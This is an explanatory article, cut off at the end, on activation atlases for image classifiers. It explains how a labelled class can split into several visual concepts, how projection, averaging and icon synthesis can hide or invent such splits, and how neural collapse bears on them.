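# Activation atlases and classes that split into several visual concepts

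## Activations, atlases and what it means for a class to split

An activation atlas is a map of the internal signals that many photographs produce in an image-processing neural network. It places similar signals next to each other and shows a synthetic picture for each region, so that a person can see what the network has learned to detect. Photographs with the same label sometimes fall into separate groups on the map.

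The label "grocery store" in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs under 1,000 labels, covers several kinds of photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used a trained network to sort the roughly 1,300 photographs in this class and found rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop seen from the parking lot. Many of the produce pictures show rows of apples or artichokes, and arguably belong under those labels instead. A classifier has to answer "grocery store" to all of them. It could do so with one concept of a grocery store, or with several unrelated concepts that are combined only in the final output.

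### Activation vectors and maps

An image network consists of layers of neurons, and each layer computes its output from the output of the previous layer. Each neuron outputs a number, called its activation, which is high when the input contains what the neuron has learned to detect. The list of activations from all the neurons in one layer is called an activation vector.

The number of such vectors an image yields depends on the network and the layer. In a convolutional network, the same neurons run over hundreds of overlapping patches of the image, and each patch gets its own vector. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the atlas on InceptionV1, a convolutional network in which a vector may hold 512 numbers. Many newer vision encoders (networks that turn an image into vectors for other programs to use) are transformers,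 which cut the image into a fixed set of patches. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of the encoder DINOv2 that outputs 261 vectors of 768 numbers per image. An analyst who wants one vector for the whole image can average the patch vectors or use the "class token", a single vector that many transformers keep as a summary. How one should read a map depends a good deal on whether it uses patches or whole images.

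A vector of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and two images that affect a layer in similar ways lie close together there. Points that crowd together form a cluster. Nobody can see 512 dimensions, so analysts use a projection to place each point on a flat page. The two usual methods are t-SNE and UMAP. t-SNE calculates how likely each pair of points is to be neighbours, then arranges the points on the page so that the same pairs are likely neighbours there. Its main setting, the perplexity, is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours a point has. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and finds a flat layout with similar links.

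t-SNE and UMAP keep neighbours together fairly well but preserve larger distances poorly, so the gap between two clusters on the page doesn't reliably show how different the clusters are. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers and interviewed researchers for *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, and concluded that people often read the gap that way.

Making an atlas involves laying a grid over the projection, averaging the activation vectors in each cell, and synthesising an image that produces each average, a step called feature visualization. A class activation atlas contains only the activations that support one chosen class. Selecting them requires an attribution, an estimate of how much an activation raises or lowers the score of that class.

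### What counts as a split

A class splits at a given layer when the activation vectors that share its label form two or more groups separated by regions of low density. This follows the statistician Hartigan's description of clusters as "regions of high density separated from other such regions by regions of ...", quoted in *Moving Up the Cluster Tree with the Gradient Flow* (Arias-Castro and Qiao, 2021).

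A split can be defined exactly using the density *f*(*x*) of the class's activation vectors at each point *x*. For a given level *t*, each connected piece of the region where *f*(*x*) ≥ *t* is a cluster. The class splits if, at some level, at least two clusters each contain a large enough share of the activations. Arias-Castro and Qiao give a one-dimensional example in which the density has two peaks, at 0.279 and 0.402, and falls to about 0.035 between them. A cut at 0.02 leaves one cluster, a cut at 0.1 leaves two, and a cut at 0.3 leaves one again because the lower peak doesn't reach that level. Since the number of clusters depends on the level, Hartigan recommended looking at all the levels together, as a tree. The analyst also has to choose how large a share is enough and estimate the density from a sample, which is hard in hundreds of dimensions.

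Not every clustering method follows this definition. K-means, probably the best known, divides the data into as many groups as the user asks for, even if no valley separates them. *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* (2024) names it as an approach without the low-density condition. Density-based methods can return a single group. *DUNE* (2026) applies one of them, HDBSCAN, to the images that activate individual neurons of DINOv2 and finds one to eight visual themes per neuron. Similarly, some classes may split while others don't, and a class may split at one layer but not at another.

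A split does not settle whether the network has one concept or several, because two groups of activations can lie far apart and still have something in common. For instance, the same change in the world may move both groups in the same direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) looked for such common directions in 46 vision encoders. One test used the step from "two" to "three" in pictures of dots, fingers, spheres and handwritten digits. Every model had a consistent direction within each type of picture. The direction carried over between types to a detectable degree in only 46.9 per cent of comparisons, and more often in models trained on images paired with text. Current encoders therefore seem to have one concept in some cases and several in others.

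The vocabulary is unsettled. "Fracture" can mean a split, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, use "fractured" for a single concept that a network computes in redundant, disconnected pieces. Sonthalia and colleagues call a concept "fragmented" when its direction doesn't carry over between kinds of picture. Nguyen and colleagues write of the "facets" of a neuron. Papers on classifier errors tend to use the term "subclasses". Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, prefer "sub-concepts", with onions and carrots as sub-concepts of "contains vegetables". Sub-concepts don't always match clusters, because a photograph can contain both onions and carrots, while most clustering methods put each point in at most one group.

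### Kinds, parts, backgrounds and artefacts

Separate groups on a map can have four quite different causes.

The pictures may show different kinds of object or different views of the same object, as with the shopfront and the produce aisle.

The groups may also correspond to parts of one object. Carter and colleagues examined the activations that support the label "fireboat" in a middle layer of InceptionV1 and found separate areas for windows, a crane and water. The network detects these pieces separately and combines them in later layers, so the three areas don't represent three kinds of fireboat. The windows alone had a stronger attribution to "streetcar" than to "fireboat".

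Pictures of the same kind of object can fall into different groups because of their backgrounds. The groups that Nguyen and colleagues found for "fishing reel" include reels on white, dark, ocean blue and forest green backgrounds.

Finally, the groups may be an artefact of the map, which can show a gap where the activations have none. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) drew 500 random points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions, and t-SNE with a perplexity of 2 split them into what looked like clear clusters. More generally, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that any t-SNE picture with clear clusters could equally have come from data in which the clusters are barely apart.

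An invented class makes it easier to compare the four. Suppose that a data set has 1,000 photographs with the label "caravan", and that only one cause is at work at a time. The maps would look roughly like this:

| Cause | The 1,000 photographs | Map with one vector per photograph | Map with ten patches per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind or view | 900 show the outside, 100 the inside | Two groups, of about 900 and 100 | Several groups, but no photograph has patches in both an "outside" and an "inside" group |
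| Parts | All show the same side, with wheel, window and tow bar | One group | A group for each part, and most photographs have patches in all of them |
| Background | All show the same side, 700 on a beach and 300 in a forest | Two groups, of about 700 and 300 | Sand and trees lie apart, while patches from the caravan itself mostly mix |
| Artefact | All much alike | Clumps that change when the analyst changes the perplexity or runs the projection again | The same |

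On the map of whole photographs, a class can form two groups because it contains different kinds of object or because the backgrounds differ. Counting the photographs in each group doesn't distinguish these cases, but looking at them helps. One can also cut a caravan out of a beach scene, paste it into a forest and check its activation vector. If the vector moves to the other group, the background made the difference.

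Parts are easy to recognise as long as there are several patches from each photograph. For the original atlas, however, Carter and colleagues took only one random patch from each of a million images, which gives broad coverage while keeping the computation manageable. The same sampling on the caravans would produce a group of wheels, a group of windows and a group of tow bars, each from different photographs, and the map would look as if there were three kinds of caravan. Identifying kinds from a patch map therefore requires more than one patch per image and a record of which image each patch came from.

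Real classes don't fit the table's categories neatly. The water around a fireboat would ordinarily count as background, but the table lists it with the parts because the same photograph contains water, windows and a crane. In the "bow tie" class, Nguyen and colleagues found ties against plain white, on one person, on two people, and on cats. The view, the background and what appears with the tie all change together, so it isn't obvious that any one of them explains the split.

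### From maps of photographs to maps of activations

Activation atlases grew out of simpler maps. In *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes* (2014), Karpathy ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through a convolutional network, took a vector of 4,096 numbers for each, and used t-SNE to arrange the photographs on a page. A flat page can't preserve all the distances between these vectors exactly, so one version of the map has coloured seams, which are bright red where neighbouring photographs are far apart in the network's space. Most later maps dropped this useful warning. A map like this puts similar photographs together, but the viewer has to guess what made their vectors similar.

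In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) visualised different "styles" of a single object class. A year later, Nguyen and colleagues grouped the images that activate a neuron and synthesised a separate picture for each group. For the "grocery store" neuron, this produced a set of pictures, where earlier methods had produced only one.

Carter and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2019. Their atlas has the global layout of Karpathy's map, but with synthesised pictures in place of photographs, and it covers combinations of neurons, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had studied neurons one at a time. Fel and colleagues later applied a modified form of the idea to DINOv2, a newer encoder. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a model that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, and used UMAP to map the dictionary's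 32,000 entries. Each point on their map is a direction that the autoencoder learned, so the map does not directly show how the images of one class are spread out. They also caution that UMAP preserves only local geometry.

### Why splits matter when inspecting a model

A split is not a fault in itself. People define a grocery store by what happens there, so pictures of grocery stores may not look alike. But someone who doesn't know that a class is split can easily draw the wrong conclusions about a model.

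Many methods summarise a class by its mean activation or by a concept vector, a single direction meant to represent the concept. This can mislead when a class splits. For the 900 outside and 100 inside views of caravans, the mean lies nine tenths of the way from the inside views to the outside views, and may well fall in a region that contains no caravans. Nguyen and colleagues saw the visual version of this problem in earlier methods, which made one picture per neuron and mixed colours, scales and object parts that never occur together.

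Accuracy figures are averages too. Suppose 90 per cent of the images in a class are outside views and the rest are inside views. If a classifier recognises 95 per cent of the outside views and 40 per cent of the inside views, its accuracy on the class is 89.5 per cent, which doesn't show that it fails on most interiors. If the interiors form a separate group on a map, the reader at least has a clue where to look.

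Groups can also expose evidence that a network should not be using. If the caravans split into beach and forest groups, sand alone might raise the score for "caravan". Carter and colleagues found such a case when they compared the activations behind "grey whale" and "great white shark". One picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching of a baseball as much as a shark's teeth and pink inner mouth. When they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark".

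## Building an activation atlas

For their general atlas of InceptionV1, Carter and colleagues used UMAP to project the activation vectors of a million random patches, one per photograph. They then laid a grid over the projection, averaged the vectors in each cell, and synthesised a small picture, or icon, for each average. The process takes several minutes to several hours.

Each step involves choices, and some of them can hide a group of activations or create one that isn't there.

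### Choosing images and patches

An atlas can only show activations that occur in the sample. If the sample has no photographs taken at night, the atlas has no region for them, even if the network handles them well. Carter and colleagues sampled from the training set to see what the network had learned to recognise. To learn why a classifier fails in use, it is probably better to sample the images it receives there. An atlas can also summarise an unfamiliar collection of images if they are run through a well-understood network.

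The sample also affects the icons. The people in the InceptionV1 atlas have a uniform skin colour, and Carter and colleagues suspect that this reflects the training photographs.

Activation Atlas generally used one million activations but found that 100,000 were often sufficient. That finding applies to overviews of a whole layer, not to finding groups within a class. A million activations include about 1,000 from each ImageNet class, and 100,000 include only about 100. If one grocery store photograph in ten shows the front of the shop, the smaller sample contains about ten patches from such photographs, and some of those will show sky or parked cars. An analyst studying one class needs many more activations from that class than a general atlas provides.

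In the middle layers of InceptionV1, each photograph produces a 14 × 14 grid of activation vectors, so a million photographs produce 196 million vectors. Carter and colleagues kept only one vector per photograph and excluded those at the edges of the grid, where the border of the picture affects the activations.

For a transformer with a class token, an atlas can use that token instead of random patches. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes atlases for UNI, a transformer trained on microscope images of tissue. They use only the class token from each image, so each point on the map represents a whole image. This avoids the confusion between parts and kinds that random patches can cause, but the map can't show which part of the image produced the activation.

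### Placing the activations on a page

Carter and colleagues used UMAP for the general atlas. For atlases of a single class, they generally got better results from t-SNE, perhaps because the data are much sparser. They consider both methods reasonable but warn that results can differ between the two methods and between settings of the same method.

UMAP's two main settings are the number of neighbours, which determines how many nearby points it links to each point, and the minimum distance, which determines how tightly it can pack points on the page. A low number of neighbours brings out fine detail but preserves less of the overall arrangement, and a low minimum distance makes clumps look denser. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) used 20 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.01 for 300,000 activations from InceptionV1, and a perplexity of 50 for t-SNE. These values are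 sensible starting points, but a group that appears at only one setting may well be a false cluster.

A smooth change across the page may not correspond to a smooth change inside the network. Along one path through the fruit in the InceptionV1 atlas, the pieces become more numerous and change in size. Another path runs from water to beach to rocky cliffs. Carter and colleagues drew these paths on the finished projection, and they point out that nobody knows what such a path looks like in the original space.

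### Averaging the activations in a cell

Choosing the grid size is like choosing the bin width of a histogram. A million activations average 2,500 per cell on a 20 × 20 grid and 100 per cell on a 100 × 100 grid. With large cells, a person can take in the whole map at a glance, but each average may combine several different things. Smaller cells keep more detail but produce thousands of icons, each based on few activations. In some of their atlases, Carter and colleagues addressed this by making the cells smaller as the reader zooms in, so that the icons become more specific. Gustav and colleagues used a fixed 10 × 10 grid for nine types of colorectal tissue and a 20 × 20 grid for larger sets of tumour images.

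Cells also differ in how many activations they contain. Sizing each icon to reflect this number is optional, but if all icons are the same size, an icon for five activations looks as important as one for five thousand.

The average itself can mislead. Suppose that a cell contains 100 activation vectors, of which 60 equal *u* and 40 equal *v*. Let *u* and *v* both have length 1 and be orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero. If activations in the layer are never negative, no neuron fires in both groups, so the two have nothing in common at this layer. The mean is

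*m* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*v*

and its length is √(0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.72. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. The cosine between *m* and *u* is 0.6 / 0.72 ≈ 0.83, and between *m* and *v* it is 0.4 / 0.72 ≈ 0.55. The mean therefore points in a direction that none of the 100 activations has. The cell gets one icon, probably a blend of the two contents, and a reader can't tell from it whether the network detected a blend in 100 photographs or two separate things in 60 and 40.

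In a more uneven mixture, the smaller group doesn't show up in the icon. If 90 activations equal *u* and 10 equal *v*, the mean has a cosine of 0.99 to *u* and 0.11 to *v*, so the icon will look clean.

One simple precaution is to compare the length of the mean with the average length of the vectors in the cell. The ratio is 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and 0.72 in the 60–40 example. But it is still about 0.91 in the 90–10 example, so a high ratio doesn't rule out a small second group. It helps more to record which photographs contributed to each cell and look at a random selection of them beside the icon.

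### Synthesising an icon

To produce an icon, the program starts with an image of random noise and runs it through the network up to the chosen layer. It compares the resulting activation vector *h* with the cell's mean *m*, calculates which small change to the image would improve the match, makes that change, and repeats. Gustav and colleagues repeated this 8,192 times for each icon.

The simplest measure of the match is the dot product *h* · *m*, which is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The program can therefore raise it by making *h* longer, even if *h* points in a different direction from *m*. If *m* has length 1, an image that produces an activation of length 10 with a cosine of 0.5 to *m* has a dot product of 5. Another image that produces an activation of length 4 with a cosine of 0.95 has a dot product of only 3.8. The first image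 scores higher even though its activation is 60 degrees away from *m*.

Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine:

(*h* · *m*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*m*‖)ⁿ

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*, and *n* sets how much the angle counts. With *n* = 0 the formula is the plain dot product. With *n* = 1 the first image scores 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the second, which is better aligned, scores 3.8 × 0.95 = 3.61. Using the cosine alone would ignore the strength of the activation, so an image that barely activates the layer could get a perfect score.

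A second refinement is to whiten the activation space. Activations usually vary far more in some directions than in others, and the high-variance directions dominate any comparison of angles. Whitening rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated across directions. Take two uncorrelated neurons with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and a target of (10, 1). An image that produces (10, 0) has a cosine of 0.995 to this target, although it doesn't activate the second neuron at all. Dividing each neuron's output by its standard deviation changes the target to (1, 1) and the image's activation to (1, 0), and the cosine drops to 0.71. The program can now raise the cosine substantially by adding whatever excites the second neuron. Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the icons but wrote that they didn't fully understand why.

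This optimisation also tends to fill an image with fine, noisy patterns that activate the network but are meaningless to people. To discourage them, the program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the network after these changes help the optimisation. It can also represent the image as a sum of waves (a Fourier representation) and adjust the waves instead of the pixels.

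Gustav and colleagues instead minimised the squared distance ‖*h* − *m*‖², so their icons have to match the length of the mean as well as its direction. In a mixed cell the mean is short, so the target is an unusually weak activation. Neither objective produces two icons when the cell contains two groups.

To see how well people can read the results, four pathologists labelled the icons that Gustav and colleagues made from a middle layer of UNI. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 when all raters agree, about 0 when they agree no more than by chance), was 0.58 for the nine tissue types, compared with 0.75 for real images of the same tissues. It reached 0.82 for a few broad groups of cancer but was only 0.11 for eleven specific cancer types.

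The pathologists also agreed less about real images of the specific cancers, and Gustav and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity comes more from the tissue than from the visualization. They may be right, but the low figure matters for studying splits whatever its cause, because sub-concepts within one label are usually fine distinctions too. An icon can reasonably indicate what sort of thing a region contains, but it is weak evidence that two neighbouring regions contain different kinds of that thing.

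### Adding class labels

Icons show what activates a region of the atlas but not which answers the region supports. For that, Carter and colleagues calculated an attribution for every activation and every class. A class's score before the network converts it to a probability is called a logit. The attribution of the activation vector *h* to class *c* is

*h* · ∇ₕ logit꜀

where the gradient ∇ₕ logit꜀ lists how fast the logit rises as each neuron's activation increases. If three neurons have activations of 4, 1 and 0 and gradients of 0.5, −1 and 3, the attribution is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. The third neuron would have the greatest effect if it fired, but it is silent and contributes nothing.

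This estimates how much the logit would fall if the patch's activation were set to zero. In the last layer of InceptionV1 before the output, the estimate is straightforward because the logits depend linearly on the activations. For earlier layers, several nonlinear layers lie between the activations and the logits, and the calculation replaces them with a linear approximation that holds only for small changes.

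Max pooling is a particularly troublesome nonlinearity because it passes on only the largest activation in a small neighbourhood. An ordinary gradient therefore attributes the whole effect to that activation and none to a neighbour that is nearly as large, which makes the attributions noisy. Carter and colleagues reduced this noise by using a smooth version of max pooling when they computed the gradient.

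The effect of a patch also depends on the rest of the photograph, so the atlas averages the attributions of all the activations in a cell and labels the cell with the class that has the highest average. Gustav and colleagues also computed attributions for the individual activations before averaging. Computing a single attribution for the mean activation would give a different result in most layers, and the mean may be a vector that no image produces. But opposite effects can still cancel in an average of attributions. If a texture raises the score of "caravan" by 2 in half of its photographs and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average attribution is zero and it looks irrelevant.

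In the atlas of a middle layer, mixed4c, one area shows beaches and bodies of water. Its cells have labels such as "starfish", "stingray", "lakeside" and "hippopotamus", even though no animal is visible in the icons. The network evidently uses the same water detectors for many classes. A region of the atlas is therefore not exclusive to the class named on it, and one class usually draws on several regions.

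Labels are less meaningful in early layers. Attributions there are small, and the top class is fairly arbitrary because a simple texture is rarely evidence for one particular class. Even a strong attribution is only an approximation, which an experiment on the network has to confirm.

### Clusters in place of a grid

Carter and colleagues also tried grouping activations with clustering algorithms instead of a grid, whose cells can mix unrelated activations. They tested k-means; spherical k-means, which compares vectors by angle and ignores their length; and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. They found the icons synthesised for the cluster centres "subjectively worse and less interpretable" than those from the grid.

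They also had a practical reason for using a grid instead of clustering. Because the layout is fixed, the grid can be made coarser or finer without moving anything, which makes it possible to zoom. Clusterings with 100 and 1,000 groups don't necessarily fit together this way.

Neither reason matters much if the aim is to find splits. The first was a visual judgement of the icons, and an icon can look good even when its cell is mixed, as in the 90–10 example. Carter and colleagues noted that a clustering algorithm finds centres close to clusters of real activations, which the grid doesn't guarantee. They left the trade-off as an open question.

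Rathore and colleagues objected that a projection distorts neighbourhoods, so averaging within one of its cells can combine activations that are not close in the original space. Their system, TopoAct, instead forms clusters in the original space and draws them as a network of linked dots, known as a mapper graph.

The graph uses one random patch from each of 300,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 per class. The program groups the activation vectors by length into 70 intervals that overlap by 20, 30 or 50 per cent. It then runs DBSCAN within each interval, and each cluster becomes a dot on the graph. Because the intervals overlap, an activation can belong to clusters in neighbouring intervals. The program draws a line between any two clusters that share an activation.

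The resulting graphs contain branches and loops. In layer mixed4c, for example, two branches lead away from a cluster of 381 activations whose most frequent classes, "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig", seem unrelated. One branch contains legs, mostly of dogs and horses, and the other contains human faces. Photographs of rugby players contain both legs and faces. When Rathore and colleagues highlighted the same activations on UMAP and t-SNE maps of the layer, the points were scattered across the whole of each map.

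A loop of six clusters in the next layer, mixed4d, links the fur, noses, ears and eyes of dogs and foxes.

To check that the leg and face branches were not an artifact of the graph, Rathore and colleagues took about 86,000 activations from the surrounding region and applied principal component analysis, a simpler projection that keeps the directions of greatest variation. The activations from the two branches were separate from their neighbours. This is decent evidence that they are distinctive, but because the check reused the activations that had produced the graph, it can't show that a new sample of photographs would branch in the same place. Rathore and colleagues say the stability of their results needs further study.

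A branch is also a weaker separation than a split. The two arms still connect through a chain of overlapping clusters, so they form a single piece at the density DBSCAN required, though they might separate at a higher density. Since the legs and faces come from many classes, this branch does not show whether any one class is split.

The method has more settings than an atlas. The user has to choose the quantity by which to sort the activations, the number of intervals, their overlap, and the distance within which DBSCAN treats two activations as neighbours. Rathore and colleagues either fixed that distance at 1,000 for all layers or set it by a rule, which gave values from 260 to 1,750. They acknowledge that users may keep adjusting the settings until they see what they want. The clusters range from a handful of activations to thousands, and the examples of branches and loops come from fairly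 small ones. TopoAct still synthesises one averaged icon per cluster, so a large cluster can have the same blending problem as a grid cell.

Building the graphs took 15 to 30 minutes per layer on servers with at least 128 processor cores, and synthesising the averaged icons took another 2.5 to 6 hours per graph. To inspect a single class, it is probably simpler to cluster its activations in the original space and use the map only for display.

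### Maps of learned directions

Some newer maps plot the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Fel and colleagues made one for DINOv2, training the autoencoder on 1.4 million ImageNet images and allowing it to use eight of its 32,000 entries for each activation vector. The autoencoder reproduced more than 88 per cent of the variation in the activations.

Points are close together on this map if their directions are similar. Fel and colleagues coloured the points by how much each direction contributes to three tasks: classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. The directions that matter for outlining objects form a tight cluster, and most of them respond to the edges of things. The directions used for classification are spread across the map.

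The map lacks some information needed to find splits. An atlas can show how many activations fall in each region, but the map shows each dictionary entry as a single point, whether it fires on ten images or a million. Entries that are close on the map also don't necessarily fire together. Fel and colleagues compared the similarity of each pair of directions with how often the pair fires on the same patch and found a correlation of only 0.28. An entry for "brown" and an entry for "fur" could fire together thousands of times and still be far apart.

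Some pairs of directions in the dictionary are almost exactly opposed, with a cosine near −1, and many of these have opposite meanings, such as white shirts and black shirts. Because the two directions lie on one line through the space, they could also be described as two ends of a single concept. The usual measures of similarity treat them as maximally different, so a large distance between two points on such a map is not good evidence that their concepts are unrelated.

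A projection sometimes shows no structure. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) describes the same kind of map for models of gene activity in single cells. UMAP produced a shapeless cloud because the directions were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.0007. When every direction is about equally far from every other, a projection has hardly any neighbourhoods to preserve. The solution was to draw a graph linking entries that fire together, instead of using the similarity of their directions.

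Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, kept the UMAP map but put a graph next to it, using data from a language model. The program covers the dictionary entries with overlapping balls in the original space, draws a dot for each ball, and links the dots of balls that share an entry. In one case, two entries about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorted their closeness. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters where the graph showed several smaller ones. This kind of disagreement is a reason not to count clusters on the map, though it doesn't establish which picture is right, since the graph depends on the radius of the balls.

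Dictionary maps are useful for browsing what a model can represent. But they complicate the search for classes that split into several concepts, because an autoencoder can itself divide a concept that the network represents as one.

### Comparing atlases and recovering combinations

Carter and colleagues list two limits that better settings won't remove. The first is that atlases don't align with each other. UMAP and t-SNE arrange each set of activations separately, so similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of two layers. The same happens with two slightly different models, and Carter and colleagues found it hard to learn anything from comparing their atlases.

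Studying splits often involves checking whether a group persists from one layer or model to the next, which can't be determined from its position on the page. An analyst who has recorded which photographs belong to each group can instead count how many from a group at one layer are still together at another. This works best with one vector per photograph, or with several patches from each, because a single random patch may show a shopfront in one sample and the sky above it in the next.

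The second limit is that an atlas loses information about how activation vectors are composed. A few hundred neurons can combine to produce an enormous variety of vectors, and an atlas makes this manageable by showing only those that occur in the sample. A patch that shows a red apple shares something with both green apples and red cars, but it can have only one position on a flat page. If that position is among the apples, nothing on the map connects the patch to the cars. For the same reason, two groups from the same class can be far apart in an atlas even though their activations share a component.

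## Choosing the layer and the stage of training

The same photographs can form several groups in one layer of a network and a single group in another. The groups can also change during training, even though the photographs and labels don't. An analyst therefore has to choose a layer and a checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) before asking whether a class splits.

### How groups merge and separate with depth

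In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues followed the label "cabbage" through three layers of InceptionV1. In mixed3b, an early layer, the icons show textures and simple patterns. In mixed4c, in the middle of the network, they show features that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water. The icons of mixed5b, the last layer before the logits, look much more like the classes themselves.

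Later layers can combine parts, as with the fireboat, because their neurons respond to a larger area of the photograph. In mixed4c, sand and water are in separate regions of the atlas, and both have a strong attribution to "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single activation seems to combine them. An analyst who mapped only the activations behind "sandbar" would probably find two groups in the middle layer and one in the late layer.

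The combined icon is not quite proof, since it could be a blend of separate sand and water activations.

Groups can also separate in deeper layers. In mixed4a, the atlas has one vague area for mammals. In mixed4b, animals and people are separate, with some fruit and food between them. From mixed4c to mixed4e, these areas divide further into small "peninsulas". Fabrics with similar textures are close together in mixed4b, while later layers show specific types of clothing.

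The number of groups in a class can therefore fall because the network combines parts, or rise because it begins to distinguish kinds. I don't think there is a single correct layer for counting groups. A middle layer shows which visual features the network uses for a class, and a late layer shows which differences remain just before the output.

### Why the last layer might show no groups

Neural collapse is a theoretical reason to expect that few differences remain. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 as a state that the last layer of a classifier approaches late in training. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists its four properties. The activations of each class shrink to the class mean, and the class means spread out until they have equal lengths and equal angles between them. The weights of the output layer line up with these means, and the classifier ends up choosing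 the class whose mean is nearest.

Wu and Papyan also give the conditions for expecting this. There must be at most one more class than there are dimensions, each class must have the same number of images, and similar images must have the same label. Training must also continue after the network has stopped making errors on the training images. Real data often fail at least one of these conditions, as with the ImageNet pictures of artichokes labeled "grocery store".

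Theorists usually explain collapse with a simplified model that leaves out the images. They treat the last-layer activation vector of each training image as a free variable, and look for the vectors that give the right answers with the smallest penalty on length. Suppose two photographs of caravans have the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), and only the first number affects the class scores. Both vectors have a squared length of 5. Replacing both with their mean, (2, 0), reduces the squared length to 4 without changing the scores. The solution with the smallest penalty therefore gives every image in a class the same vector. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (2026) proves this for a squared-error version of the model, whatever numerical code represents the classes.

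If a real network reached this solution, images of the inside and the outside of a caravan would have identical activations in the last layer, and no clustering method could tell them apart. But the model doesn't require activations to be computed from pixels, as they are in a real network.

### Measuring the collapse

The usual measure of how far the activations have collapsed is NC1. It compares the spread of activations around their own class mean with the spread of the class means around the overall mean:

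NC1 = (1/*C*) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here *C* is the number of classes. Σ_W is the within-class covariance, the average of (*h* − *μ*꜀)(*h* − *μ*꜀)ᵀ over all classes, where *h* is an activation vector and *μ*꜀ is the mean of its class. Σ_B is the between-class covariance, the average of (*μ*꜀ − *μ*)(*μ*꜀ − *μ*)ᵀ, where *μ* is the overall mean. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is nonzero and leaves the other directions at zero.

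If one neuron has mean activations of 10 and −10 for two classes, and a standard deviation of 2 within each class, the within-class variance is 4 and the between-class variance is 100. NC1 is then ½ × 4/100 = 0.02. If the standard deviation falls to 0.2, NC1 falls to 0.0002.

However, NC1 doesn't measure variation in directions where the class means are the same. Suppose the first neuron outputs exactly 10 or −10, depending on the class, while a second neuron outputs 1 for half of the images in each class and −1 for the other half. Each class consists of two separate groups, yet NC1 is zero, because each class varies only in a direction that the pseudoinverse leaves out. With five classes, the class means differ in at most four directions, while a last layer may have 512. A class can therefore split cleanly in one of the other 508 even when NC1 is low.

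A split can also survive when the whole class shrinks. If two groups are 0.01 apart and each is only 0.001 wide, a gap still separates them, although they look like one point on a map of all classes.

### Training with merged labels

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) tested whether sub-concepts survive collapse by creating classes with known sub-concepts. The researchers merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They then trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on the merged labels, which didn't distinguish an airplane from a dog.

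The network did collapse by the usual measures. NC1 fell, and the means of the five labels approached the equal lengths and angles that the theory predicts.

Yang and colleagues also calculated the average squared distance between the activations of every pair of original classes, which includes the directions that NC1 leaves out. They measured it at several epochs, including 20, 120, 240 and 349 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Images of the same original class came together first, followed later by classes that shared a label, such as airplanes and dogs. At the end, when the training error was zero, airplanes and dogs were closer to each other than to images with other labels, but airplanes were still clearly closer to other airplanes than to dogs.

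For each merged label, a two-dimensional t-SNE projection of the activations showed the original classes as well-separated clusters. The airplane and dog clusters, which shared a label, were still well separated after 1,000 epochs. The differences therefore lasted longer than any normal amount of training, though the experiment can't rule out that they would disappear with more training.

To measure how much of the original classes remained, Yang and colleagues used k-means to split each t-SNE map into two groups, which gave them ten new labels without using the original ones. They trained a linear classifier on the network's activations with these labels and tested it on the original ten-class test set. Since the new groups had no names, they tried each possible matching to the original classes and reported the best accuracy. It was above 93 per cent, close to that of a ResNet-18 trained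 on the ten original labels from the start.

I find this convincing evidence that the sub-concepts survived, because the groups matched airplanes and dogs so well. K-means would have returned two groups for any label, and t-SNE exaggerates clusters, but neither explains that match. If k-means had split each label arbitrarily, the final accuracy would have been around 50 per cent. The result also held on test images, so the network had not merely memorised the training set.

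Yang and colleagues set the number of sub-concepts to two, so their experiment doesn't show that the method can discover an unknown number of them. Deciding how many groups a class has requires a separate test.

### When the differences are smaller

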